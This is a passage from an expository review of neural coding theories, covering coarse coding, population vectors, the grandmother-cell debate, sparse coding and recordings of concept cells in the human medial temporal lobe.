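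The units could instead have circles, with randomly scattered centres and a radius one fifth of the large square's width. Each unit alone would then be a much poorer guide to the dot's position, because its circle covers about 13 per cent of the square instead of 1 per cent. But the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of any circle. A path across the middle passes through about 40 circles, entering and leaving most of them, so the same 100 units produce roughly 70 different patterns along it. One active unit shows only that the dot is somewhere in a large circle, but the full pattern usually narrows its position to a very small region, inside all the active units' circles and outside all the others.

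Hinton and his colleagues called this coarse coding. For n units with zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions, they showed that

accuracy ∝ n · r^(k−1)

If each small region has its own unit, accuracy grows only as the kth root of n, where n is the number of units and k is the number of properties they represent together. The benefit of broad tuning depends on k. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius of the region each unit responds to makes the code 2⁵, or 32, times as accurate. With only one property, such as the angle of a slit, accuracy does not depend on the radius.

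The result suggested another explanation for why visual cells with complicated trigger features often have large receptive fields. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that the large fields might help to locate an object accurately, whereas researchers usually took them as a step towards recognising it wherever it appears.

They described several limits of coarse coding. If two dots fall within the same circles, the pattern no longer shows where each one is, so the circles should be no wider than the usual distance between objects. Nearby positions also activate nearly the same units, so they tend to have nearly the same effects on the rest of the network. This suits reaching for an object, where a small change in position calls for a small change in movement, but not mapping words to meanings, where "cat" and "cap" need quite different effects. The calculation also treats the units as perfectly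 reliable. If they were noisy, a dot just inside the edge of a circle would sometimes fail to switch the unit on, and the network would confuse many of the 70 patterns.

### The population vector

Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner studied broad tuning in the motor cortex of monkeys at Johns Hopkins University. They trained the monkeys to hold down a central button and then push whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The eight buttons lay in different directions in three-dimensional space, each 12.5 centimetres from the centre. The researchers recorded from single cells in the arm area of the motor cortex while the monkeys performed the task.

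They found no cell that fired for only one or two neighbouring directions. Of 282 cells in one animal, 224 followed a simple rule:

firing rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the baseline firing rate, and k is the strength of the tuning. The cell fires fastest for movements in its preferred direction, slowest for movements in the opposite direction, and at its baseline rate for movements at right angles. Another 41 cells showed no significant relation to direction, and the firing of 17 varied with direction in some other way.

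To read a direction from the whole group, the researchers drew an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction. The arrow's length was the difference between the cell's firing rate and its baseline, and it pointed the opposite way if the rate was below the baseline. They added all the arrows and called the sum the population vector.

In a two-dimensional example with four cells, each cell has a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a tuning strength of 10, and the arm moves 30 degrees upwards from the rightward direction.

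| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Contribution to the right | Contribution upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.7 | +8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Up | 25.0 | +5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Left | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Down | 15.0 | −5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The contributions add up to 17.3 to the right and 10 upwards, an arrow at 30 degrees, although no cell prefers that direction. The two cells that slowed down contributed as much as the two that sped up.

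The exact answer depends on evenly spread preferences. Suppose there are only three cells, which prefer right, up and the diagonal between them. Their arrows for the same movement add up to about 37 degrees, because their preferences cluster around the diagonal and shift the sum towards it. Other ways of combining the three rates would give the correct angle, so the error comes from how the rates are combined, not from missing information.

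With 224 cells, the population vector missed the true direction by 15.8 degrees on average. With 12 of these cells chosen at random, the average error rose to 29.7 degrees. In earlier experiments, the researchers calculated the vector every 20 milliseconds after a target lit up and found that it predicted the direction of the reach before the arm moved.

This shows that the direction of a reach can be decoded from broadly tuned cells. It does not show that the spinal cord adds vectors, or even that the cells' purpose is to signal direction, since the muscles and forces involved also change with the direction of the reach. Barlow's fourth dogma fails here, because most of the cells change their activity with every movement. But the older habit of describing cells one at a time still works well, because each cell in this population code has a property that an experimenter can name.

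### Four meanings of "grandmother cell"

By the 1990s most psychologists and neuroscientists had rejected grandmother cells in favour of distributed codes. Mike Page, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire, defended local units in *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (Page, 2000), and Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol defended grandmother cells in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (Bowers, 2009). Bowers has since complained that critics keep attacking a theory nobody holds, and he is partly right, because at least four definitions of "grandmother cell" were in use.

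Gross defined a grandmother cell as a neuron that would respond only to one complex and meaningful stimulus. Page used a looser definition, calling a model localist if every familiar item of some type, such as every known face, had at least one unit that responded to it more strongly than to anything else. The unit could respond quite strongly to other faces, and the model could also contain distributed representations. Bowers required that a unit "codes for" one familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, required only that a cell's activity have a meaning without reference to the activity of other cells.

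| Definition | Is a weak response to a second face allowed? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to one thing only | no | any reliable response to something else |
| Responds most to one familiar thing | yes | a familiar thing with no such cell |
| Codes for one familiar thing | yes | recognition that survives the loss of all the cells coding for a thing |
| Has a meaning on its own | yes | activity that means nothing until other cells are known |

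Many cells qualify under Roy's definition but not under Gross's. Hubel and Wiesel's line detectors and the motor cells in the monkey experiment each have a meaning of their own. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) also counts cells that respond to a whole category, such as animals or houses, as evidence for grandmother cells. One can accept all of Roy's evidence and still deny that any cell stands for a particular grandmother.

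James McClelland, who co-wrote the 1986 chapter, and David Plaut replied to Bowers in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010). They found his phrase "codes for" unclear and suggested that he was talking about where a system keeps its knowledge. Their example is a 1981 model of reading, which has a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. When the model reads "time", several letter units become active, each of which is also active for many other words. Activity in the letter layer is therefore local with respect to letters and distributed with respect to words. But the knowledge that "time" is a word lies only in the connections of one word unit, and without that unit the model would no longer recognise the word.

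On this reading, recordings of activity can't settle the matter, because a cell's firing doesn't show what would happen if the cell were missing. Most of Bowers's evidence consisted of recordings.

### The objections and the localist replies

The oldest objection to giving each thing its own neuron is that there are too many things to see and too few neurons. In his *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton uses the example of a big yellow Volkswagen. He asks whether a neuron for this combination would be set aside in advance or created on the spot, and how it would be related to the neurons for "big" and "yellow".

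Localists answer that they never proposed such a neuron. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers quotes his own earlier statement that the theory covers only familiar items, not novel faces or thoughts. A crying grandmother would activate one set of cells for the grandmother and others for the crying. This restriction keeps the number of neurons needed manageable. Plaut and McClelland estimate that there are about a billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that is important for memory. A billion neurons would be enough for about 55,000 familiar things if each had 18,000 cells, as a mother does in Lettvin's story, or for a million if each had a thousand. The objection therefore defeats a theory of how the brain represents every possible scene, but not a theory of how it identifies familiar people and objects.

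Duplicate cells, like those in Lettvin's story, also answer the objection that losing one neuron would erase a grandmother from memory. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, accepts this redundancy as a useful part of a local code. Redundancy requires more neurons, and it protects better against scattered cell deaths than against a stroke, which can destroy all the copies if they lie close together.

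Local codes have more trouble with new objects, because they need a spare unit with suitable connections whenever someone meets a new person. Hinton and his colleagues calculated that if a million units each connect at random to 10,000 others, the chance that even one unit connects to a given set of six others is one in a million. A distributed code can represent the new person with a new pattern over existing units. Localists have proposed indirect connections through several layers of intermediate units. These almost certainly provide a route, but each route ties up several units and wastes most of their other connections.

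Plaut and McClelland thought the deeper problem for localist theories was deciding what should count as one thing. They imagined the piece of toast that Bowers ate on the morning of 28 February 2009. He had never seen that piece before, so he could recognise it only from his experience of other toast. A localist can reply that one unit stands for toast in general, but toast varies in its bread, browning and topping, and sometimes these differences matter. Adding units for kinds of toast will always leave out some further difference. If each remembered piece has its own unit and all these units help to recognise the next piece, the knowledge is spread over many units and the theory is no longer localist. In a distributed code, similar pieces of toast have overlapping patterns of activity, and experience can increase or reduce the overlap as needed.

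This argument is strong for things like toast but weaker for grandmothers, because a person meets the same grandmother thousands of times and has good reason to treat her as one individual. *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, by Bowers, Nicholas Martin and Ella Gale, again limits the question to how people identify familiar things. A brain could use dedicated cells for a few thousand familiar individuals and overlapping patterns for everything else. The local code would then explain only a small part of seeing, and a distributed code would have to explain the rest.

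The last standard objection, which Rolls stressed, is that a local code doesn't reflect similarities between things. This is true of cells that are either on or off and respond to a single thing, but not of Page's units, which respond in proportion to how well the stimulus matches the one they have learned. Page's great-aunt looked like his grandmother, so a cell for the great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to a picture of the grandmother, but hardly at all to one of Giant Haystacks, a very large British wrestler.

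Page used this point against an influential 1996 recording study, in which Larry Abbott, Edmund Rolls and Martin Tovée analysed the responses of 14 face cells in monkeys. They estimated that an observer reading N cells could tell apart about 3 × 2^(0.4N) faces with 50 per cent accuracy, or about 21 faces from 7 cells and 145 from 14. With a local code, the number of distinguishable faces should grow only in proportion to the number of cells, so they concluded that the code was truly distributed.

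To test the inference, Page built a network he knew to be localist. He took 110 pictures of faces, described each by 50 numbers, and gave each picture its own unit. A unit received more input the closer the displayed picture was to its own, with some noise added, and the most active unit was always the displayed picture's own. He then analysed the units as Abbott's group had analysed the cells, leaving out the displayed picture's own unit. Again, the number of faces an observer could distinguish grew exponentially with the number of units. Each unit added between 0.23 and 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 bits for the monkey cells.

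Exponential growth is therefore no sign that a code is distributed. But the same result makes Page's own theory hard to test. As he acknowledged, if local units can produce nearly the same recordings as a distributed code, recordings can't easily confirm local units either. To rule out local units, an experimenter would need to record from most of the relevant cells while showing most of the familiar faces. His favourite positive evidence is a 1994 study of monkeys that had learned to associate pairs of patterns. Some cells responded best to the patterns in one pair, and less as the experimenters altered the shapes. Their responses had clearly come to reflect what the monkeys had learned. But each of these cells responded to two different patterns, so it fits the idea of one cell for one thing only if a pair counts as one thing.

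### Do the selective cells do anything?

Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accepted that very selective cells exist and asked whether they matter. They imagined a machine that measures a customer's health and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. A light turns red whenever the machine is about to serve pie. An engineer who recorded from the light would find it perfectly selective for pie, but the machine would serve the same food without it.

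A grandmother cell could have the same position in the brain, receiving signals from the cells that recognise the grandmother but sending none to the cells that control speech or movement. It might instead be a bottleneck that carries nearly all the signals between these two groups. Only then would the loss of a few cells remove one person from memory. Thomas and French thought it most likely that the cell would be one contributor among many.

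Thomas, Marc Van Hulle and Rufin Vogels analysed 219 neurons recorded in the inferior temporal cortex, where Gross had found hand and face cells, while monkeys sorted pictures into trees and non-trees. A computer program that learned from the neurons' responses identified the category 83 per cent of the time. Removing the 57 neurons that responded to only one category made no significant difference to its accuracy. Removing 49 broadly tuned neurons, which responded to both categories but more strongly to one, made it much less accurate.

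The likely reason is that none of the selective neurons responded to all the trees. Each fired for only a few, so a silent neuron gave little information, and together they probably covered too little of the category. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against grandmother cells, which ought to respond to their subject in almost any picture. The researchers also removed the neurons only from the recorded data. They showed that a program could decode the category without the selective cells, but not whether the monkey's brain uses them.

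The other evidence came from people with brain damage. Some lose the ability to recognise faces or living things, and some have more trouble with fruit and vegetables than with animals. Thomas and French knew of no patient who had lost knowledge of one familiar person but of no one else. A review of 79 cases in which patients had lost knowledge of particular categories contained no example. A stroke usually destroys too much tissue for such a narrow loss, but early Alzheimer's disease can do more limited damage. Thomas and French expected the disease to occasionally destroy just the cells that represent one person, because neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to respond to similar things.

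The absence of such patients counts against a bottleneck with all its cells in one place, but less against copies spread through a larger area. Thomas and French's own argument about neighbours also weakens this evidence, because the cells for one aunt may lie among the cells for other relatives, and damage would then affect several people at once. So they had good grounds for saying that nobody had demonstrated a causal role for such cells, but weaker grounds for claiming that the cells have little or no effect on recognition.

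A 2006 experiment shows that some selective cells influence perceptual judgments. Seyed-Reza Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky trained monkeys to judge whether a picture hidden in visual noise was a face or something else. While the monkeys looked at the pictures, the researchers passed a weak electric current through small sites in the inferior temporal cortex. At sites where the neurons preferred faces, the current made the monkeys more likely to report a face. The effect was greater where this preference was stronger and where the surrounding tissue shared it, and it also depended on the current's timing.

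Activity at the face-selective sites can change what the monkey reports, so the sites are not like the light on the food machine. But the current excited many neurons, including any broadly tuned ones nearby, so the experiment can't show what a single cell contributes. The current also biased the monkey's judgement of whether it saw a face, not whose face it was, so a distributed code for individual faces, made up of cells that all prefer faces, would predict the same result. And because the experimenters only added activity, they showed that the sites can influence the judgement, but not that the monkey needs them to make it.

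### Sparse coding

Plaut and McClelland also objected to how localists build models. In *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, their earlier reply to Page, they argued that modellers should let a network learn its own representations instead of deciding in advance what each unit means. By 2010 they thought such a network would tend to use many units at once when similar inputs need similar outputs, which helps it to generalise. If similar inputs need different outputs, as with faces and names, it would tend to use fewer units to limit interference. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, discuss another possible reason for selective cells in the cortex, which is that they let a person keep several items in mind at once without "ghost" items.

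In 1990, Földiák proposed a network that learns a code between the extremes of one active unit and most units active. It follows three rules. The connection from an input to a unit strengthens when both are active together, so units come to detect features that often occur together. Each unit adjusts its threshold so that it is rarely active. Units that are often active together develop inhibitory connections, which discourage them from detecting the same thing. In simulations, familiar patterns came to activate few units, while new ones activated larger combinations.

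Bruno Olshausen and David Field stated the aim as a single quantity to minimise, in papers published in 1996 and 1997. They treated a small patch of a photograph as a sum of learned patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient:

E = Σₚ [I(p) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(p)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

I(p) is the brightness at point p, φᵢ is the ith learned pattern, and aᵢ is its coefficient, which serves as the activity of unit i. The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how far the sum is from the patch. The right-hand term is a penalty on the coefficients, and λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a smaller penalty. One choice for S is the absolute value |aᵢ|, which penalizes an activity of 4 as much as two activities of 2 and does not penalize a silent unit.

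Learning alternates between two steps. First, the program holds the patterns fixed and adjusts the coefficients for each patch until E stops falling. In this step, units with overlapping patterns inhibit one another, because once one of them has accounted for part of the patch, the others have less left to account for. Then the program holds the coefficients fixed and changes each pattern slightly to reduce the remaining error, with the largest changes to patterns whose units were strongly active. It repeats the two steps over many thousands of patches. It also has to control the size of the patterns, since otherwise it could reduce the penalty by making the patterns ever larger and the coefficients ever smaller, without making the code sparser.

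The set of patterns, or dictionary, is overcomplete if it contains more patterns than the data have dimensions. Many combinations of patterns can then produce the same patch, and the one with the lowest penalty is used. For example, an image with only two pixels might have a dictionary of three patterns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The image (3, 4) equals 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), with a total activity of 7. It also equals 5 times (0.6, 0.8), which has a lower penalty because only one unit is active and the total activity is 5. The penalty also makes the coefficient slightly too small, so with λ at 0.2, E is lowest at 4.9 instead of 5.

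Someone recording from a unit can therefore see it stop responding even though its own pixel hasn't changed. For the image (3, 0), the unit for (1, 0) is active. If the other pixel brightens to 4, that unit becomes inactive because the unit for (0.6, 0.8) now accounts for the whole image. Olshausen and Field suggested that this kind of competition could explain why simple cells in the visual cortex don't respond exactly as a weighted sum of the light in their receptive fields would predict.

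They trained the system on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes. The system had no built-in information about edges, but most of the 192 patterns it learned were short stripes, each confined to a small part of the patch, with its own angle and width. These stripes resemble the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel had mapped in cats. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which images vary most, instead gives patterns that spread across the whole patch. The stripes therefore come from requiring a description with few active units, not from the strongest statistical regularities alone.

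The objective is close to a mathematical version of Barlow's second dogma, that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with the fewest active neurons. The error term measures how incomplete the representation is, and the penalty stands in for the number of active neurons. λ sets the trade-off between them, which Barlow hadn't specified. The result also supports his third dogma, that trigger features match combinations that are common in the environment, although the learning in the program could stand for evolution or an animal's experience. Sparse autoencoders later applied a similar objective to artificial networks.

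Sparse coding partly satisfies both sides of the grandmother-cell dispute. Each unit has a pattern that an experimenter can look at and describe, but an image is always a combination of several patterns. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the number of active units doesn't determine what each one stands for. Page simulated a network in which every face had its own unit and calculated a standard index of sparseness for it. The network scored 0.85, even though Rolls and Alessandro Treves take values above about 0.6 as signs of a very distributed code.

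It is also uncertain whether the cortex minimises anything like E. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained similar edge-like filters in 1997 by making the outputs as statistically independent as possible, so the filters' resemblance to simple cells doesn't show that sparseness is the cause. Sparseness was also difficult to measure directly, because physiologists usually recorded from a few cells at a time. They could measure the fraction of stimuli that activated one cell, but needed to know the fraction of cells that one stimulus activated. Földiák points out that the two fractions must be equal when averaged over all the cells and all the stimuli. However, physiologists skipped cells that seemed unresponsive, and including those cells would have lowered the average.

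## Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe, 2005–2026

Most of the recordings in the dispute over grandmother cells came from monkeys, which can't read a name or tell an experimenter whom they recognise. Epilepsy surgery gave researchers a way to record from people. When drugs don't control a patient's seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes deep in the brain for seven to ten days to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the electrode tips can pick up the spikes of individual cells while the patient looks at pictures on a laptop. The electrodes often go into the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala, and the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex next to them.

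### Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, reported 21 recording sessions with eight such patients. In a screening session, they showed about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, including some chosen after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second, in shuffled order, and the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained a human face. In a testing session soon afterwards, they showed three to eight views of each person or thing whose picture had made at least one cell respond. This tested whether a cell responded to the person or thing, or only to one photograph.

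The researchers recorded 993 units in the testing sessions. A unit is a group of spikes with a similar shape. In each of the 343 single units, the spikes probably came from one cell. The other 650 were multi-units, which mixed the spikes of several neighbouring cells. The researchers showed each picture six times and took the median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after it appeared. They counted a response if the median was at least two spikes and more than five standard deviations above the unit's average before pictures appeared. By this strict criterion, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and those units responded on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures.

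To test whether a unit responded consistently to different photographs of a person, the researchers lowered a threshold on its responses step by step, noting the share of that person's pictures that exceeded it and the share of all other pictures that did. They plotted one share against the other and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 if every picture of the person excites the unit more than any other picture does, and about 0.5 if the person's pictures are ranked at random among the others. They called a unit invariant if its area was larger than those for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Fifty-one units met this criterion: 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to items of food.

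The most famous of these was a single unit in one patient's left hippocampus. It fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and weakly or not at all for the other 80 pictures. It produced nearly five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after her picture appeared, compared with an average of 0.02 in the 700 milliseconds before a picture. It did not respond to photographs of her with the actor Brad Pitt, so its activity did not simply indicate that she was in view.

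A unit in another patient's right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played. It did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry. It also fired for the written words "Halle Berry". Eight of the 132 responsive units fired both for pictures of a person or thing and for its written name. In 2021 researchers found artificial neurons that respond to pictures and words in a similar way.

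One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a unit in the patient's hippocampus responded to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". Its activity therefore matched what the patient believed the pictures showed, which is evidence that such units respond to concepts. However, it was a multi-unit, meaning the recording could combine signals from several cells, so two neighbouring cells, each responding to one building, could have produced the same result.

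Researchers later called these cells concept cells. Some laboratories use the term only for cells that respond to a name as well as to pictures.

### How many things excite one cell?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for not calling these neurons grandmother cells. Some units responded to more than one person or object. The sessions were too short to test more than a tiny fraction of what a patient might recognise. And because the researchers had found effective pictures so quickly, each cell probably responded to other things they hadn't shown.

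Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two individuals or objects, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because six of the eight were multi-units, each of which could have contained two very selective cells. The speed of the search is better evidence. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 things and the researchers show 94 of them, chosen at random. If a cell responds to only one thing, the chance that the pictures include it is 94 in 10,000, or about 1 per cent. If a cell responds to 0.5 per cent of things, the chance that the pictures include at least one of them is 1 − 0.995⁹⁴, or about 38 per cent.

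| Share of things that excite a cell | Chance that 94 pictures include at least one | Expected number among 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 90 |
| 0.5% | 38% | 376 |
| 1% | 61% | 611 |

Thousands of copies of each grandmother cell would not help, because every copy has the same 1 per cent chance. *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, a Scientific American article by the discoverers of the Aniston cell, argues separately that if only one cell among billions responded to Aniston, they would almost certainly never have found it. That rules out a single cell for each person, but not many copies, such as the 18,000 mother cells in Lettvin's story.

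Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked backwards from the recordings to the share of things that excite a cell, which they called a. Their data came from 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. They treated every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing the data. If one cell then responds to s of S pictures, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each value of a proportional to

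aˢ(1 − a)^(S−s)

If a cell responds to one of 100 pictures, the most likely estimate is that it responds to 1 per cent of all pictures, even if it is a true grandmother cell whose one picture happened to be in the set. A single cell therefore gives a poor estimate, so Waydo and colleagues combined all the units in each session, including those that responded to none of the pictures.

Their average estimate was 0.54 per cent, with a likely range of 0.2 to 1 per cent. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, a cell at 0.54 per cent would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. A typical picture would excite about 5 million of the billion or so neurons in the medial temporal lobes. The estimate rises to 1.2 per cent if the threshold for a response is three standard deviations instead of five. In a later calculation reported in Discover (2009), the same group estimated that about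 a million cells respond to each image and that each cell responds to a few dozen images.

Waydo and colleagues regarded their figure as an upper bound. The wires mostly miss silent cells, and the researchers had favoured familiar pictures, which may excite more cells than unfamiliar ones. The figure also depends on the assumption that the cells identify objects. If the cells instead keep track of a few hundred things that currently matter to the patient, each cell might respond to only one or a few of them.

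The model's fit to the recordings was mixed. For a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, it predicted that 15.9 units would respond, but the average was 7.9. Those units responded to at least two pictures each on average, instead of the predicted 1.3. Waydo and colleagues had assumed that all cells share the same value of a. A mixture of many extremely selective cells and a few broadly tuned ones would give fewer responsive units and more responses from each. Including several views of the same person would have a similar effect, since the model treats each picture as a separate thing.

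In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin argued for such a mixture. In their analysis of the 2005 data, less than 5 per cent of the detected cells belong to a broadly responding population, and the rest could be grandmother cells. They also suggested that for every cell the researchers reported, there may have been about 30 silent ones near the wires. In that case the 993 units would represent about 30,000 cells, and 94 pictures would excite about 280 of them even if each cell responded to just one thing in 10,000. The Aniston cell, which hardly fired until her picture appeared, is the kind of cell a recording would miss if the right picture weren't shown.

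This weakens the sampling argument only if the silent cells would respond to the right picture, and nobody knows whether they would. Up to two thirds of the hippocampal cells that researchers isolate in anaesthetised rats may stay silent when the animals are awake and behaving, for unknown reasons. Collins and Jin showed that the recordings are compatible with grandmother cells, not that such cells exist. Quian Quiroga's group kept to the other interpretation, given in the title of Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008), *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*.

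In *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), Quian Quiroga and Kreiman replied to Bowers's 2009 defense of grandmother cells. Bowers repeated that the theory covers only familiar things, but this doesn't answer Waydo and colleagues' estimate of 50 to 150 objects per cell, because those objects are familiar too. His allowance for weaker responses to similar things is a better answer, because Waydo and colleagues counted every response above the threshold equally. Their method can't distinguish a cell with 100 equal responses from one with a single strong response and 99 weaker ones. But this allowance would not explain a cell that responds strongly to two people who have nothing in common.

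### Cells for remembering

People can lose much of the medial temporal lobe and still recognise what they see. In the 1950s surgeons removed much of it on both sides from a patient known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories, but he did about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. If Lettvin's surgeon removed every concept cell from Portnoy's hippocampus, Portnoy would probably still recognise his mother when she visited, but he might not remember the visit the next day.

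Concept cells give only limited support to Barlow's doctrine. They resemble his cardinal cells in that each is highly selective and only a small share are active at once. But Barlow was explaining perception, and concept cells respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, in a region that doesn't seem necessary for perception.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, treat concept cells as building blocks for memories of events. On this account, a group of cells called an assembly represents each concept without its visual details and points to other parts of the cortex that store those details. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2015), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe how different cues could lead to the same concept. A photograph of a person activates some cells in the assembly that represents that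 person, and the spoken name activates others. Either subset then activates the rest, a process known as pattern completion.

Two assemblies can share cells, which gives the brain a way to store an association between two concepts. Suppose you meet a friend in a café. Some cells in the friend's assembly may start to fire for the café as well, and from then on either one can remind you of the other. But unrelated concepts would also share some cells by chance. If each excites a random 5 million of a billion cells, they will have about 25,000 in common, so associated concepts would have to share more than that.

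In 2015 Matias Ison, Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried tested whether cells can acquire a new association quickly. They found a picture that excited a cell and one that did not, and had the patient learn to associate the two. Some cells then began to respond to the second picture within the experiment. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, in about half the cases the new response came as quickly as the old one, as far as the researchers could measure. They take this as evidence that the cell's own tuning had changed, since the response should take longer if the second picture merely reminded the patient of the first. In the other cases, such a reminder could still explain the response.

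If a cell's tuning follows experience, the things that excite it may be linked only by that person's experience. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another fired for Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not for the films' star, Sylvester Stallone. A cell for the category "*Friends* actors" or "people in *Rocky*" should have responded to everyone in it. However, researchers can easily find some link between two celebrities after seeing a cell respond to both. The cases are persuasive only if researchers measure the association separately and also check pairs to which the cell did not respond.

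Some researchers think that hippocampal cells instead represent whole episodes, such as seeing a particular person at a particular party. Collins and Jin pointed out that a cell for one episode could look like a concept cell in a short experiment, because it would respond to the person in the episode, and only later turn out to respond to other parts of the same event. Researchers have recently reported cells that are active both when patients imagine an episode and when they recall it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the experimenters compared only one trial of each kind, and that patients may have thought of the same person both times. A better test uses two episodes involving the same person. Hernan Rey and colleagues, including Quian Quiroga, ran such a test with more trials and found in 2025 that the cells responded in the same way in both contexts.

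### Firing without the picture

In 2024 Marcel Kehl and colleagues described cells that respond to both a smell and a picture of its source. The same year, Sina Mackay and colleagues recorded from patients learning which items belonged in which places. They found concept cells for the items and a separate group of cells in the parahippocampal cortex for the places. Both groups fired more strongly while patients were learning pairings that they later remembered.

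A cell can also fire for a picture that doesn't show its concept. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. After a delay, 33 of the neurons responded to a picture of something else, but only when the task required patients to compare that picture with the neuron's own concept. Some of the pictures that excite a cell may therefore do so because they make the patient think of the cell's concept, in which case the cell stands for fewer things than a count of its responses suggests.

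Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons*, followed cells through a night. The morning before, they showed 17 patients 100 to 150 pictures to find ones that excited a cell. They wrote each patient a short illustrated story around up to 12 of these pictures. Patients learned their story in the evening and recalled its items in order six times before sleeping and once more the next morning.

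Niediek and colleagues tracked 1,415 units, of which 339 responded to at least one picture. They excluded the 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 selective units. Eighty-six of these also responded to the written name of what the picture showed, and the researchers reserved the term "concept cells" for them. This selection partly explains why each of the 86 responded to exactly one picture, so that result can't serve as evidence for grandmother cells.

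During recall, the picture of each item appeared only after the patient had tried to name it. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before the picture they respond to appeared than before other pictures. Nothing on the screen could have caused this difference, so it is good evidence that the cells take part in remembering. The experiment doesn't show whether their firing brings the memory to mind or follows from it. The 15 concept cells in the parahippocampal cortex showed no such effect.

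At night, concept cells for items in the story became active again during slow-wave sleep, the deep stage that researchers associate with storing memories of facts and events. They often fired close enough together to strengthen the connections between them, particularly during brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus called sharp-wave ripples. But they did not fire in the order of the story.

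This differs from what happens in rats and mice. Their hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot, and during sleep these cells can fire again in the order of a recent route. Niediek and colleagues attribute the difference to when the cells acquire their tuning. Place cells tend to fire in certain sequences before an animal enters a new place, and can then come to represent locations there in the same order. The human cells already responded to their pictures before the patients read the story, so their existing sequences would not be expected to match its order. If this is right, the cells' activity in sleep reflects the content of the story, and its order must be stored in some other way. Patients also remembered about 94 per cent of the items the next morning, which made it hard to test whether more activity at night leads to better memory.

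### Related people or similar faces?

The memory account depends on concept cells responding to who someone is. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* that some cells in the same regions respond to what a face looks like. Emanuela De Falco and Hernan Rey, who helped write the paper, had previously worked with Quian Quiroga on how concept cells encode associations.

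In the main experiment, 12 patients looked at 500 photographs, ten for each of 50 celebrities, and pressed a button whenever a photograph repeated. Of the 1,577 cells that fired often enough to analyse, 155 responded selectively to particular people, 53 of them to one person and 102 to two or more.

To find out what the people who excited each cell had in common, the researchers passed the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces and used its activations to place them on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. The network had no information about the celebrities' careers or marriages, so the map reflected only their appearance. For each cell, the researchers marked the places on the map where its firing was higher than in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. For 42 of the 102 cells, all the people who excited the cell fell within one continuous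 region. When the researchers stopped requiring cells to be selective for particular people, they found 417 such "feature neurons" in total.

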